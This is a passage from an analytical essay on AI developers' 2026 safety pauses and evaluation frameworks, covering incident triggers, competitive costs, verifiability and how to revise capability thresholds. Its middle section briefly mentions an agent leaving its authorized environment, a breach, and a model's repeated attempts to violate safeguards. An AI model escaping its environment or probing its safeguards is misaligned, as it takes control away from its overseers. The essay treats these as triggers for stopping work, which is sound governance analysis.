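Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The distinction will often be unclear, because a tool that finds faults in training runs may make them both safer and more productive. An outside evaluator could review projects that use the exemption, and Anthropic could delay sharing the results of those projects with its capabilities teams.

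### Promised in advance or improvised

Few of these responses followed directly from a rule that existed beforehand.

| Response in 2026 | Cause | Promised in advance? | Stated condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Incident | No | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Strictest controls on work with Astra | Evaluation results | Partly, in its framework | A result that excludes the Critical level would be the natural one |
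| OpenAI's held frontier run | Both | Partly | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Astra's restricted cyber access | Evaluation results | Safeguards promised, form decided later | Gradual expansion, with no test result specified |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | No | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Evaluation results | No published pass mark | None, since OpenAI dropped the release |
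| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Neither, according to Anthropic | No | Satisfactory progress by January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Neither | Announced as an experiment | 14 days |

OpenAI's response to Astra came closest to one promised in advance, because the company's framework already linked the Critical level to stronger safeguards. OpenAI had no equivalent rule for responding to the breach, and said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

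An incident can reveal a capability or a weak safeguard that no test was designed to find, so a framework should also treat serious incidents as triggers. For example, it could require an automatic stop if an agent leaves its authorized environment, name the people who can order the stop, and list the checks needed before work resumes. The developer could set these rules without predicting how an agent might escape.

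OpenAI has begun to write something similar. Its guidelines for a safety case before training, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes them, provide for recorded dissent, approval by senior leaders, the ability to roll a model back and a review after each incident. Mowshowitz welcomed them but wanted more people to have a veto, including the board. He also wanted an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help, because a model's repeated failed attempts can warn developers before one succeeds.

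### Competitive cost and claims nobody can check

Both companies say that waiting hurt them, but the remarks quoted here don't include an amount. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

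WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly half of a three-month lead over a US rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a rival that didn't pause would increase its own about 1.5-fold in those six weeks. Anthropic should lose less ground than this because its smaller research projects continue.

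Critics doubt that the company gave up much. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so only a run that customers could not see was delayed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence about whether the delay hurt the company. In June, Scientific American reported that skeptics saw an earlier call for a pause as a business strategy, partly because it came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

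A precaution can be worthwhile even if it is cheap or good for business. The critics' doubts matter more for predicting what a company will do when caution becomes expensive. Delaying a release while other new products are already on sale is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back its only competitive model.

The more basic objection is that outsiders can't check the delay, because they saw neither the original November schedule nor the work that Anthropic put off. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October is some evidence of the delay, since it mentioned one of "more than a month". Because the filing came first, Anthropic did not invent the delay for the November essay, and METR's finding about faster progress, published in November, is unlikely to have been the cause.

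A developer can make the next pause easier to verify by giving an outside evaluator the training run's planned start date before announcing a delay. If the evaluator has access to job records, it could then confirm when the run began and what other training continued.

When a company slows down alone, the result also depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its largest models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He thought Anthropic could do this because it was ahead. He advised against announcing a commitment, for legal reasons, but an unannounced response is hard for the other company to recognize and rely on.

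President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but a few days later Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit. If it succeeded, someone other than OpenAI would decide when the pause could end.

### Revising the rule without fitting it to the model

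Karnofsky defended imperfect early rules partly because research alone could take decades to produce mature ones. A developer that adopts such a rule must be able to correct it when it fails. But developers usually look hardest for mistakes in a rule after it has stopped a model they want to use.

Suppose every audit of a test is equally likely to find that it overstates capability by 2 points or understates it by 2. If the developer corrects only the overstatements, the trigger rises by an average of 1 point per audit. Five audits would remove, on average, 5 of the 13 points in the earlier safety margin, even if every correction was accurate. To avoid this, the developer should audit tests on a fixed schedule, including tests on which models scored comfortably within the safe range, and correct errors in both directions.

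The developer should also distinguish a problem with the test from a problem with one model's result. Suppose the trigger is 47 and a new model scores 49. If some test questions leaked into the model's training data, the developer should test it again on new questions and leave the trigger at 47.

If the developer instead believes that faulty scoring gives every model 3 extra points, the trigger should rise to 50, and the new model would be below it. But older models' scores should then also be 3 points too high. Suppose rescoring three of them shows that their scores were too high by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. The average is 1 point, which supports a trigger of 48, so the new model would still have to stop. Leaving the new model out of this calculation prevents its result from influencing the limit it has to meet.

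The developer should keep its definition of the danger level the same during such a correction. A better test may justify a new trigger, but it does not justify tolerating more harm. If the developer has learned that the danger is smaller, for example because society has better defenses, it should make that case separately, with evidence that does not come from the blocked model.

The developer also has to make it easy to see which promises it has withdrawn. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 to define each level of its policy in advance. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's safeguards in May 2025, its policy had capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the promised warning-sign evaluations. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old approach.

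Anthropic made that revision seven months before the release, so it did not change this promise at the last moment. But the main version history did not clearly mention that the promise had been removed, and readers could find the removal only in a linked document showing the edits. A notice period would not have solved this. Each new version should begin by listing the promises it removes or weakens and naming any model currently in training that would benefit from the changes.

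If the old rule turns out to have blocked a safe model, an exception could be approved by the outside body proposed earlier, which would decide whether a stopped developer may continue. An exception would let the developer use that model without weakening the rule for later models, as a higher trigger would. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which might take on the outside body's role if it were independent enough of its founders.
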